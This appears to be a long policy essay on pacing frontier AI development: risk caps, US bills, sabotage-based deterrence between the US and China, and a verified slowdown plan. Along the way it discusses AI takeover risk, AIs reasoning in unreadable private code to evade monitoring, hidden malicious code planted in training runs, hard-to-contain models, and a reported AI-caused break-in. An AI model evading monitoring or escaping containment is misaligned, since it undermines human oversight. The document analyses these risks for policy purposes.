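Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own models. Lifland's group projects that keeping the wait in place throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The company is also delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks. Because its other research continues, the projected delay to dangerous capabilities is two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,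 Häggström (2026) changes the 50 km/h to 85 km/h in light of the new figures.

The fourth and most ambitious mechanism limits danger instead of speed. Several outside organisations, each with the same access to a company as an employee, would estimate the chance that the company's work over some coming period leads to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average these estimates and require the company to keep the average below a set maximum. A company could comply by slowing down or by making its work safer, for instance by choosing a less efficient AI design whose reasoning people can read.

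Lifland and colleagues illustrate this with a full-speed takeoff that has a 75% chance of ending in AI takeover. They suppose the rule could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the limit would be roughly 1% per company per month, which over 18 months gives a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The monthly limit would have to be lower for a longer takeoff, because the same 1% adds up to about 60% after 30 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

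The risk limit depends on assessors' judgment, so it is the easiest mechanism to corrupt. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and nobody could prove that a lenient estimate was biased. A government could also use harsh estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule about compute is harder to abuse this way because it applies equally to every company. In August, Lifland and colleagues called the risk limit their best guess at the ideal system. By December, Lifland was arguing that limits on research compute are more promising for now.

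The group's views on timing have also changed. In August all its members favoured aggressive pacing starting around the time companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates of when this would happen ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether pacing should start sooner. One danger in waiting is that AI may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that it has passed this one. Lifland now recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiating an international deal.

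### Whether China would win

The most common objection to domestic pacing is that slowing AI would give China the lead. Senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether it would, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The usual reply is Kokotajlo's point that slowing the leader also slows the follower. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms discovered by Americans or stolen from American companies.

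Lifland and colleagues estimate that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. These figures imply that without American work to copy, Chinese developers would advance at only a third to two thirds of the frontier's present speed. If copying made no difference, China would catch up in four to eight months. Having no American work to copy would therefore delay it by another four to eight months.

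There is good evidence that copying happens. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described increasingly aggressive attempts by Chinese companies and state-backed operatives to steal American AI, and cited a memo from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the complaint. There is less evidence on how much copying contributes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. The Chinese companies must be making up for this gap somehow, but very good researchers could account for part of it. The essay *America First* calls the Chinese teams "extremely talented". It concludes that pacing American AI would probably slow foreign open models as well, based on one researcher's rough estimate of how much each factor matters. So China would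 probably slow down, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

A supporter of racing could argue that if China learns from the models that American companies release, the companies could keep their best ones private and continue at full speed. Lifland and colleagues answer that the companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. They think that pacing while improving security as fast as possible could even leave America with a larger lead when it matters most.

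China may also be less eager to race than the objection assumes. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told the same House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. But China's government could change its aims if it saw its main rival stop. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would use export controls to make it harder for China to catch up, and he backs three bills on the subject.

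Even on the favourable estimate, domestic pacing gains about a year, which is close to the time Amodei thinks alignment needs. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, so he sees American rules mainly as a way to reach an international agreement. If China comes close to overtaking, his group would want the United States to speed up again.

### What the companies do voluntarily

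Companies could pace themselves without a law, but the record so far is discouraging. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. It has since argued that a pause by one company would merely "change who the front-runner is" (quoted second-hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes 2026).

In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

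Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says. This may well spread habits that are easy to adopt, but a long pause requires a large sacrifice, and a rival can gain more by ignoring it than by copying it. Amodei also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

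Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is the most substantial voluntary step so far. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, according to its own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has agreements with METR and three other organisations. This is an improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Kokotajlo told the Senate that OpenAI gave METR six days on its premises for that investigation and access to only one of several incidents.

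Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a bank listens to its supervisors because the government can punish it, and METR has no such power behind it. Evaluators can tell the public that a company has broken a promise, but they can't make the company stop. They are still worth having early, because the mechanisms for limiting compute, research models and risk all need outsiders who already know how the companies work.

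The White House has begun to push in the same direction. Its task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The bills before Congress

It is unclear how far a president could go without Congress. Lifland and colleagues believe the government could require pacing today, though they acknowledge that some of their proposals may need legislation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no existing statute mentions compute shares or limits on capabilities. The president would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, and nobody has used either to pace a technology. The Supreme Court has also read the emergency powers narrowly, ruling 6–3 that they do not authorise peacetime tariffs.

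Congress was slow to respond. In early September, with the Senate still in recess, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that legislators were focused on other matters. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By early December, there were also three bills to regulate frontier AI that Hashim and colleagues considered serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for testing advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

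Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement alone would not slow a company that used its best models only internally.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican, would do the most to set the pace of AI development. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, presumably including compute. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research.

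The draft would make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, favours that principle: "if you break it, you pay for it." Amodei and Mowshowitz support liability but think it insufficient, since no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale they fear.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, the limits on growth could begin in July 2028, about five months before Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

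## Deterring or sabotaging rival projects

Neither the United States nor China can slow the other's AI projects through its own domestic rules. A government that fears a rival's progress and has no treaty to limit it could threaten to disable the rival's AI projects, or could attack them without warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on the threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

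### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If the country lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too. In either case, rivals have both reason and the means to stop the project, because frontier AI depends on a small number of enormous data centres. A government that understands this should expect its bid for sole control to fail, and so should not make one.

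A state worried about a rival's project escalates in steps, starting with espionage. It can move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the failure looks like an accident, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical strikes. The early steps are meant to warn the rival while it can still back down.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts that MAIM works by pre-emption, and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's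 nuclear programme. But the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* has two other parts. Under nonproliferation, governments would keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Under competitiveness, they would use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and the United States would make more of its own chips.

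Deterrence and nonproliferation are hard to combine. Deterrence requires rivals to be able to see into each other's projects and damage them. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security, which is designed to keep out the most capable states. Yet nonproliferation requires companies to keep out everyone else, so a company would have to stop a criminal gang from stealing its model while leaving Chinese intelligence a way in.

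### What deterrence needs, and what a fast takeoff does to it

A state can only threaten a project it can see. Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much power and give off so much heat, but it is much harder to tell what their computers are doing. If better software drives the takeoff, a company could start it in a building it already owns, and satellite pictures would show no change. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the theory assumes. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a determined state to get the information it needs. That may be true today, but many people who want to slow AI down also want the companies to fix their security.

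Both sides also have to recognise when a project has gone too far. The proposed line is an "intelligence recursion", another name for fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could approach this line in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. For example, AI completes a rising share of Anthropic's research with little supervision, and a Chinese official watching that share rise would struggle to decide when to act.

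Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. A government can also use mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far, even if no limit was set in advance. Their argument is plausible if takeoff lasts for years, since governments would have time to recover from misreading each other.

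In a fast takeoff, the attacker may be too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spies need two months to confirm that a recursion has begun, leaders need a month to agree on a response, and a cyberattack takes two weeks to carry out. The attack would be complete three and a half months after the recursion began. A three-month takeoff would be over by then. A six-month takeoff would leave ten or eleven weeks, and a government that doubted its cyberattack had worked might go straight to missiles. A two-year takeoff would leave plenty of time to start gently and wait for the rival to respond.

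The attack also has to work. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Defenders of MAIM reply that these steps are slow and expensive, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A saboteur might not need to destroy anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so, which might make the United States hesitate to trust the model with military work.

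Finally, each government has to believe that the other would attack. China would first have to conclude that American superintelligence threatened its survival, and Delaney notes that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. American leaders would then have to take China's threat seriously, although China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried. They say that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that ideas about what is normal can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

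Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague lines by citing the threat of nuclear retaliation in America's 2018 nuclear posture review, but that threat also weakens their argument here. Wildeford and Delaney cite it as a reason for China not to launch a cyberattack on American AI. If it has helped to protect the power grid, it might protect data centres too, and the United States could then race without much fear of sabotage.

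It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI would let one country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that it would only if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, and that countries would then take great risks to preserve their ability to strike. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every warhead, because a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If dozens of warheads survived, China might decide to tolerate an American lead. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Erica Lonergan cites MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Delaney takes the idea more seriously, but puts the chance that it will delay AI by six months or more at only about 25%.

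### Whether a threatened government would stop

Even a believable threat of sabotage may not persuade a government to halt its AI programme. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja) point out that a country that halts its programme loses essentially what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. It might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

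To illustrate the argument with made-up payoffs, suppose that getting to superintelligence first is worth 100 to a government, that having no programme is worth 0, and that sabotage succeeds 80% of the time. Racing is then worth 20 on average (0.2 × 100), which is better than halting. The attacker could make halting the better choice if successful sabotage also did damage beyond the loss of the programme. That extra damage would have to be greater than 25, because 0.8 × 25 cancels out the expected gain of 20. But the more harm an attacker threatens, the closer it comes to threatening war.

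Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government has choices other than racing and halting. They would aim the threat at especially risky methods, such as a recursion, to give the government a reason to choose safer ones. If slower development is worth 40 to the government in the example, slowing down is better than gambling for an average of 20. The threat can then work without any extra damage, provided the government believes that its rival will leave the slower programme alone. A government that races anyway would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would also slow it down.

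This reply answers the RAND argument in theory, but in practice it makes the line between permitted and forbidden research even more important. A government that keeps getting attacked while it follows the rules has little reason to keep following them.

### The risk of escalation

The most serious objection in the RAND critique is that MAIM could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Each side would watch the other's AI projects with near paranoia, without a reliable way to tell when the danger had become critical. The critique warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in his later essay. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a government might mistake an attack on its AI for the start of a wider war. Supporters of MAIM would therefore like countries to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would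 kill fewer people and do less damage to anything else.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that governments will fear each other's progress whether or not anyone publishes a doctrine, and they think agreed warnings and regular talks are safer than improvised attacks. They see sabotage as self-defence because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. Russia complicates any arrangement between Washington and Beijing. Its AI industry is weak, so it could lose all hope of catching up, and Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer outright war if it could no longer disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their models.

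Governments would fear rival projects even without a doctrine of pre-emptive attack, but the doctrine makes a false alarm more dangerous. If spies wrongly report that a rival's AI has begun recursively improving itself, a government that has promised sabotage is under pressure to carry it out, where one that had promised restraint might only protest.

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that would make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI, while gathering better intelligence on each other and investing enough to keep up. The United States would also hide, disperse and harden its data centres, and prepare the rest of society for disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes a more resilient AI industry and better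 defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, at different times in different fields, so that no country ever faces sudden defeat. He expected the more immediate danger to come from separate incidents, including some in which AI systems caused harm on their own, and the later break-in at Hugging Face fits that description. A gradual takeoff would give his approach time to work. In a fast one, hardened data centres could rule out a frightened rival's milder options, and it might then have to choose between firing missiles and accepting whatever the winner decided to do.

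### Sabotage to widen a lead

MAIM requires both countries to remain vulnerable. A government could instead use the same methods to hold back its rival while protecting its own project. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls this Plan B and contrasts it with the international deal it recommends. SmarterX, an AI education company, sums up Plan B as a US-led coalition fighting China. In the scenario, the president brings American AI development into a single government project and steps up cyberattacks on China's data centres. The campaign later includes physical attacks.

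A campaign limited to cyberattacks is less likely to start a war, but it may not gain much time. China could repair its systems, restart training from saved copies and attack American data centres in return. If the United States is three months ahead and the attacks make China's work take 30% longer, the lead grows to just under four months. Under the most generous assumptions in the earlier example of a company using its lead for safety research, that would allow about 10 ordinary months of research instead of 7.5. Destroying data centres and chip factories could gain far more time, since factories take years to build, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

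The extra time helps with alignment only if America uses it to slow down, and the Project warns that it might not. A president who had justified the attacks by insisting that China must never get ahead would find it hard to explain why America was now holding back. If the American project kept going at full speed, the race would continue, with less time for safety than planned and more risk of war. The attacks would also have destroyed much of the trust the two countries needed for a deal.

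In the paper's scenario, analysts conclude in 2031 that China will reach superintelligence by the end of the year. The president can go to war or order a handoff, which means letting AI systems take over critical decisions without effective human checking. The paper would advise the president to refuse both and change course. In its view, even a well-executed Plan B is worse than a verified slowdown or halt.

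Their preferred deal still keeps a threat in reserve, which they call mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence could lead to agreement, because they doubt that wary rivals would accept limits on AI unless each could detect and stop violations.

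## A verified slowdown between the United States and China

A verified slowdown is an international agreement to advance AI slowly, in which each side can check that the other is complying. The most detailed proposal for one is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In the story, the United States and China make the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence by ten years, until 2040. Larsen, who led the work, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

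The plan's four guiding principles are that governments should buy time for safety work, make AI research public, let many companies and countries reach the frontier, and keep the build-up reversible in case the deal collapses.

### From the first deal to 2040

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner proposes joint regulation to China. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because its leaders also fear disruption and loss of control, and because they are losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) thinks China would accept equality but never a deal that preserved America's lead, which American leaders may not want to give up.

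*Total research transparency would be nice* calls the first version of the deal a stopgap that the two countries put together in a rush. They declare their chips, inspect each other's sites and stop training new models. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, the ban on large-scale research lasts about six months. A ban is easier to check than a speed limit because inspectors don't need access to the other side's code. Meanwhile, engineers prepare the monitoring equipment for a more permissive system, which Alexander says would take a year or two.

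The two countries then move their chips into licensed data centres that both can audit, and send all new chips there. This is easier because only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still develop and sell the models. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

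By 2035 in this plan, AI matches top human experts in almost every field, and the two countries stop raising the limit on its capabilities. Enormous numbers of AI systems then work on alignment, along with medicine and most other problems. The plan does not assume that these systems are aligned, so it relies on secured facilities and constant monitoring for safety. The countries pause at this level because those measures might contain an expert-level AI but would not contain a superintelligence.

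The cautious restart comes around 2040, if researchers are by then very confident that they have solved alignment. It begins with a partial handoff, in which AI systems get the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. A president could still set the budget, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles in support of a coup. In the story an intelligence explosion soon follows, but Alexander says this is only for the narrative. If the aligned AIs wanted until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe, he would give them that time.

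A deal in 2029 might be too late. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody slows down, and the monitoring equipment would still take time to install. He also regrets that the story contains no serious American regulation before the deal. He now thinks domestic rules might be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely.

### Publishing the research

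Under what the Project calls total research transparency, companies would publish nearly all their AI research, including algorithms and code, but keep the model weights secret. Ordinary data centres would run finished models for customers, who would have about as much privacy as they do today. Research data centres would train new models and log everything. Anyone could buy computing time in them and run experiments on the latest models.

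Each research centre could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, to prevent theft of the weights. A thief using the whole connection would need just over three weeks to take a two-terabyte model and 19 years to take a 600-terabyte one. Alexander's statement that theft would take decades is therefore true only of extremely large models.

The Project's main reason for openness is that it would improve regulation. Officials who want to know whether a new training method is dangerous now have to ask employees of the company that invented it. If the records were public, academics and rival companies could check the company's safety claims and catch mistakes. Many more alignment researchers could also study the newest systems.

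Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. For example, a company might gain an advantage from an AI that reasons in a private code instead of readable text, though this would make the AI harder to monitor. If competitors could see and copy the method immediately, the company would gain little from using it.

Publication also helps companies in other countries catch up, which is meant to prevent a few people from controlling all the best AI. Kokotajlo wants the leading companies spread across several countries because a government could nationalise every company on its territory. Courts and legislatures could also look for signs that a developer had trained its AI to serve the developer's own political interests.

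The Project considered more secretive arrangements. It guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure perimeter but could come and go, 47% would still leak, because they would remember what they had learned. Keeping them inside and cutting off their communications would reduce leakage to 14%. The Project calls these guesses very rough and says it lacks expertise in security. It accepts the extra leakage from total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. It expects the leading companies and much of the American government to dislike the idea.

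### Why the plan favours more chips

Plan A relies more on extra compute than on better algorithms to improve AI, partly because chips are easier to control. A covert project can use a published algorithm but not a data centre it has no access to. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a covert project needs, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

Another reason is safety, because with plenty of compute, developers can reach expert level by building a very large model that reasons in readable text. With less compute, they might need a more efficient design whose reasoning nobody can follow. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers this a major advantage, though he criticises other parts of the plan in *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* (2026). Chips also suit the principle of reversibility, because governments can destroy them if the deal fails.

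The plan still moves fairly quickly because Alexander and the Project think going too slowly is also dangerous. Their biggest worry is that the deal will collapse, as several arms treaties have, before anyone has used the extra time. A covert project with hidden chips could also become dangerous after a decade or so. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might one day be able to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not watch every computer that powerful. Alexander adds that the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might help prevent. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

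### Mutually assured compute destruction

The growth in compute makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Suppose a crisis over Taiwan ends the deal in 2033 and both countries resume racing. Davidson calculates from the Project's figures that the world would then have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. He cites a Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare it would be about three times as fast. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

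| Year the deal collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Length of the explosion, at fivefold speed per tenfold compute | Length at threefold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4 to 5 days |

The shortest times are probably unrealistic. A reader of Davidson's essay points out that some steps have to happen in order, and if an experiment takes a week, extra chips won't produce the result sooner. But even six weeks would leave governments little time to respond.

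Davidson compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. Unused algorithms add to the risk. In the scenario, companies could research and publish methods that the Consortium, an international body, then bans as too dangerous to use. A government that left the deal could start using the banned methods immediately.

The Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy or seize them, and China would put its new ones in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending encrypted permission. If the deal broke down, either country could shut off or destroy the other's new data centres, and owners would probably wreck their own machines before the other side could capture them. Both countries would be left with roughly the compute they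 had before the deal.

Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and says the plan could work without it, but at greater risk. He thinks that if the deal collapsed, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway. He wants to give them a way to do it that is less likely to start a world war.

This arrangement avoids some problems with the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. The two countries would agree in advance on what counts as a violation, and each would know where the other's new data centres were. But each would still have to detect cheating and act in time. Davidson worries that a delay of a few days could be fatal, because the cheater could copy its model to another site or send troops to protect its data centres. He suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. A third power would complicate matters further,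 because if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

His greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also stop a government from punishing a cheater, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The government would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots to stop it from rebuilding quickly. By then these would make up most of the physical economy, and the companies that owned them would lobby hard against destroying them.

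China would have a further reason to hesitate, because destroying all the chips outside protected storage would leave it with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half. In the plan's figures for 2040, America has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but their protected chips are split in the proportions from before the deal, when America had 80% and China 8%. If neither side carried out its threat, though, China would enter the new race much stronger than it is today. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a global dictatorship, but he thinks Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises this risk.

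He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the deal, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy before anyone checked it.

A supporter could reply that speed is only part of the danger. By 2033, researchers would have done several years of open alignment work, and a fast explosion that begins with well-understood AI might be safer than a slow one that begins with poorly understood AI. Whether it would be safer depends on how much that research achieves.

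### Algorithms that nobody can recall

Total research transparency conflicts with the plan's aim of reversibility, because governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget a published algorithm. It also works against security. One group of officials would be trying to protect the most capable AI from thieves while another published instructions for building something similar. People could also use published techniques to improve models whose weights were already public.

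The Project's main protection is to have companies discover fewer such algorithms. Regulators would limit algorithmic research, and companies would have less reason to pursue it if they couldn't keep the results to themselves. But companies also do research for reasons other than profiting from secrecy. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its competitors built on it.

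A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden leaps usable with little compute have been rare. If that continues, most published discoveries will be of limited use to anyone without a large data centre. The argument is weaker for the late 2030s, when vast numbers of expert-level AIs could be looking for such a leap. The plan would then depend on restricting those AIs to approved work.

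### Holding AI at expert level

The pause in 2035 is supposed to hold each copy of an AI at the level of top human experts for about five years. But Kokotajlo also expects the AIs to be much faster and cheaper than people, and Alexander imagines billions of them working on alignment alone. Together they might outthink every institution that supervises them. They would also know about any published methods for going beyond expert level.

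Alexander gives two main reasons why the pause might hold. Expert-level systems might be similar enough to today's for existing alignment techniques to mostly work. If those techniques failed, people would still control the buildings, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for misbehaviour. Without a race, developers could also take more care.

Anthropic and OpenAI employees have told Axios that their strongest models are difficult to contain, which makes the first reason look weaker. But the companies tested those models under competitive pressure, much of which Plan A would remove.

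Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he predicts that people and AIs working together on alignment during the pause would probably reach wrong answers, and that people would go ahead anyway. But he thinks attempting Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

### The economic projections

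Although Plan A slows AI down, it predicts the fastest economic growth in history. World output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's scenario. That averages about 70% a year, compared with the 3% or 4% that Kokotajlo gives for today. He argues that once machines can do nearly all human work, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots. The workforce and output might then both double every year or faster.

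Governments in the story limit growth to about one doubling a year and confine AI-run industry to special zones that other countries can inspect. They do this partly because they fear falling behind each other. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one growing at 100%. After ten years, the ratio of America's output to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3).

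Most white-collar workers lose their jobs, so the United States pays everyone a "citizen's dividend". It starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for rapidly falling prices. In the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Larsen and his co-author Romeo Dean discuss a dividend of $10 million by 2040. The payments are also meant to build support for the slowdown, because voters are more likely to back one that makes them rich.

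Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument absurd. If such a central premise is wrong, he sees little reason to trust the rest of the scenario or the policies it supports, just as a jury may disregard the rest of a witness's testimony after the witness lies about one important fact.

Other forecasts of AI's effects are far lower. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, modelled an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and got growth of 15% a year, which would quadruple the economy in a decade. RAND estimated that fully autonomous AI would add, at most, an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth compared with AI that only assists people.

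Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap to what economists call weak links. Production goes only as fast as its slowest necessary step, so automating all the others may achieve little. A robot crew could build a house in a day but still have to wait three months for a permit. Kokotajlo's argument assumes that machines can take over almost every step. Jones and colleagues model only cognitive work up to 2030, so their 15% figure does not directly contradict what he expects once robots are common. But it shows how much his forecast depends on robots.

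Mowshowitz thinks the projections are too optimistic but that the plan would still make sense if growth were much slower. The case for inspecting data centres does not depend on a 200-fold boom, and slower growth would also leave fewer resources that could fuel an intelligence explosion. But smaller economic gains might reduce public support for the deal. And if growth is slow because AI can't replace human researchers either, the danger may be decades away. In that case, Mowshowitz says, people should oppose Plan A, because it would have real downsides and no real benefits.

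Buterin, who is unsure how fast AI will advance, wants both camps to agree now on signs that would justify a slowdown. His suggestions include unemployment above 25% and a "super-pandemic". People who think the danger is exaggerated could agree because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, since AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. The signs might also come too late, because an AI could become dangerous inside a company before it had put many people out of work.

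### Restricting chips instead of algorithms

Under one alternative, which reverses the plan's emphasis on compute, governments would stop building chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the racers would have roughly the chips they had in 2030, without a hundredfold build-up to exploit. Davidson leans towards starting this way because it keeps more options open, since a government that has held back on chips can build them later.

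A tight limit on chips would also spare regulators some difficult judgments, because counting chips is simpler than judging research. Suppose a company publishes a method for making its chatbot's conversation smoother, and users notice that the model also seems slightly cleverer. Under Plan A, regulators in several countries would have to decide whether this was forbidden algorithmic progress, and they might face hundreds of such cases. Some supporters of tight chip limits would let algorithmic research continue and rely on the shortage of compute to slow it down. One of them guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

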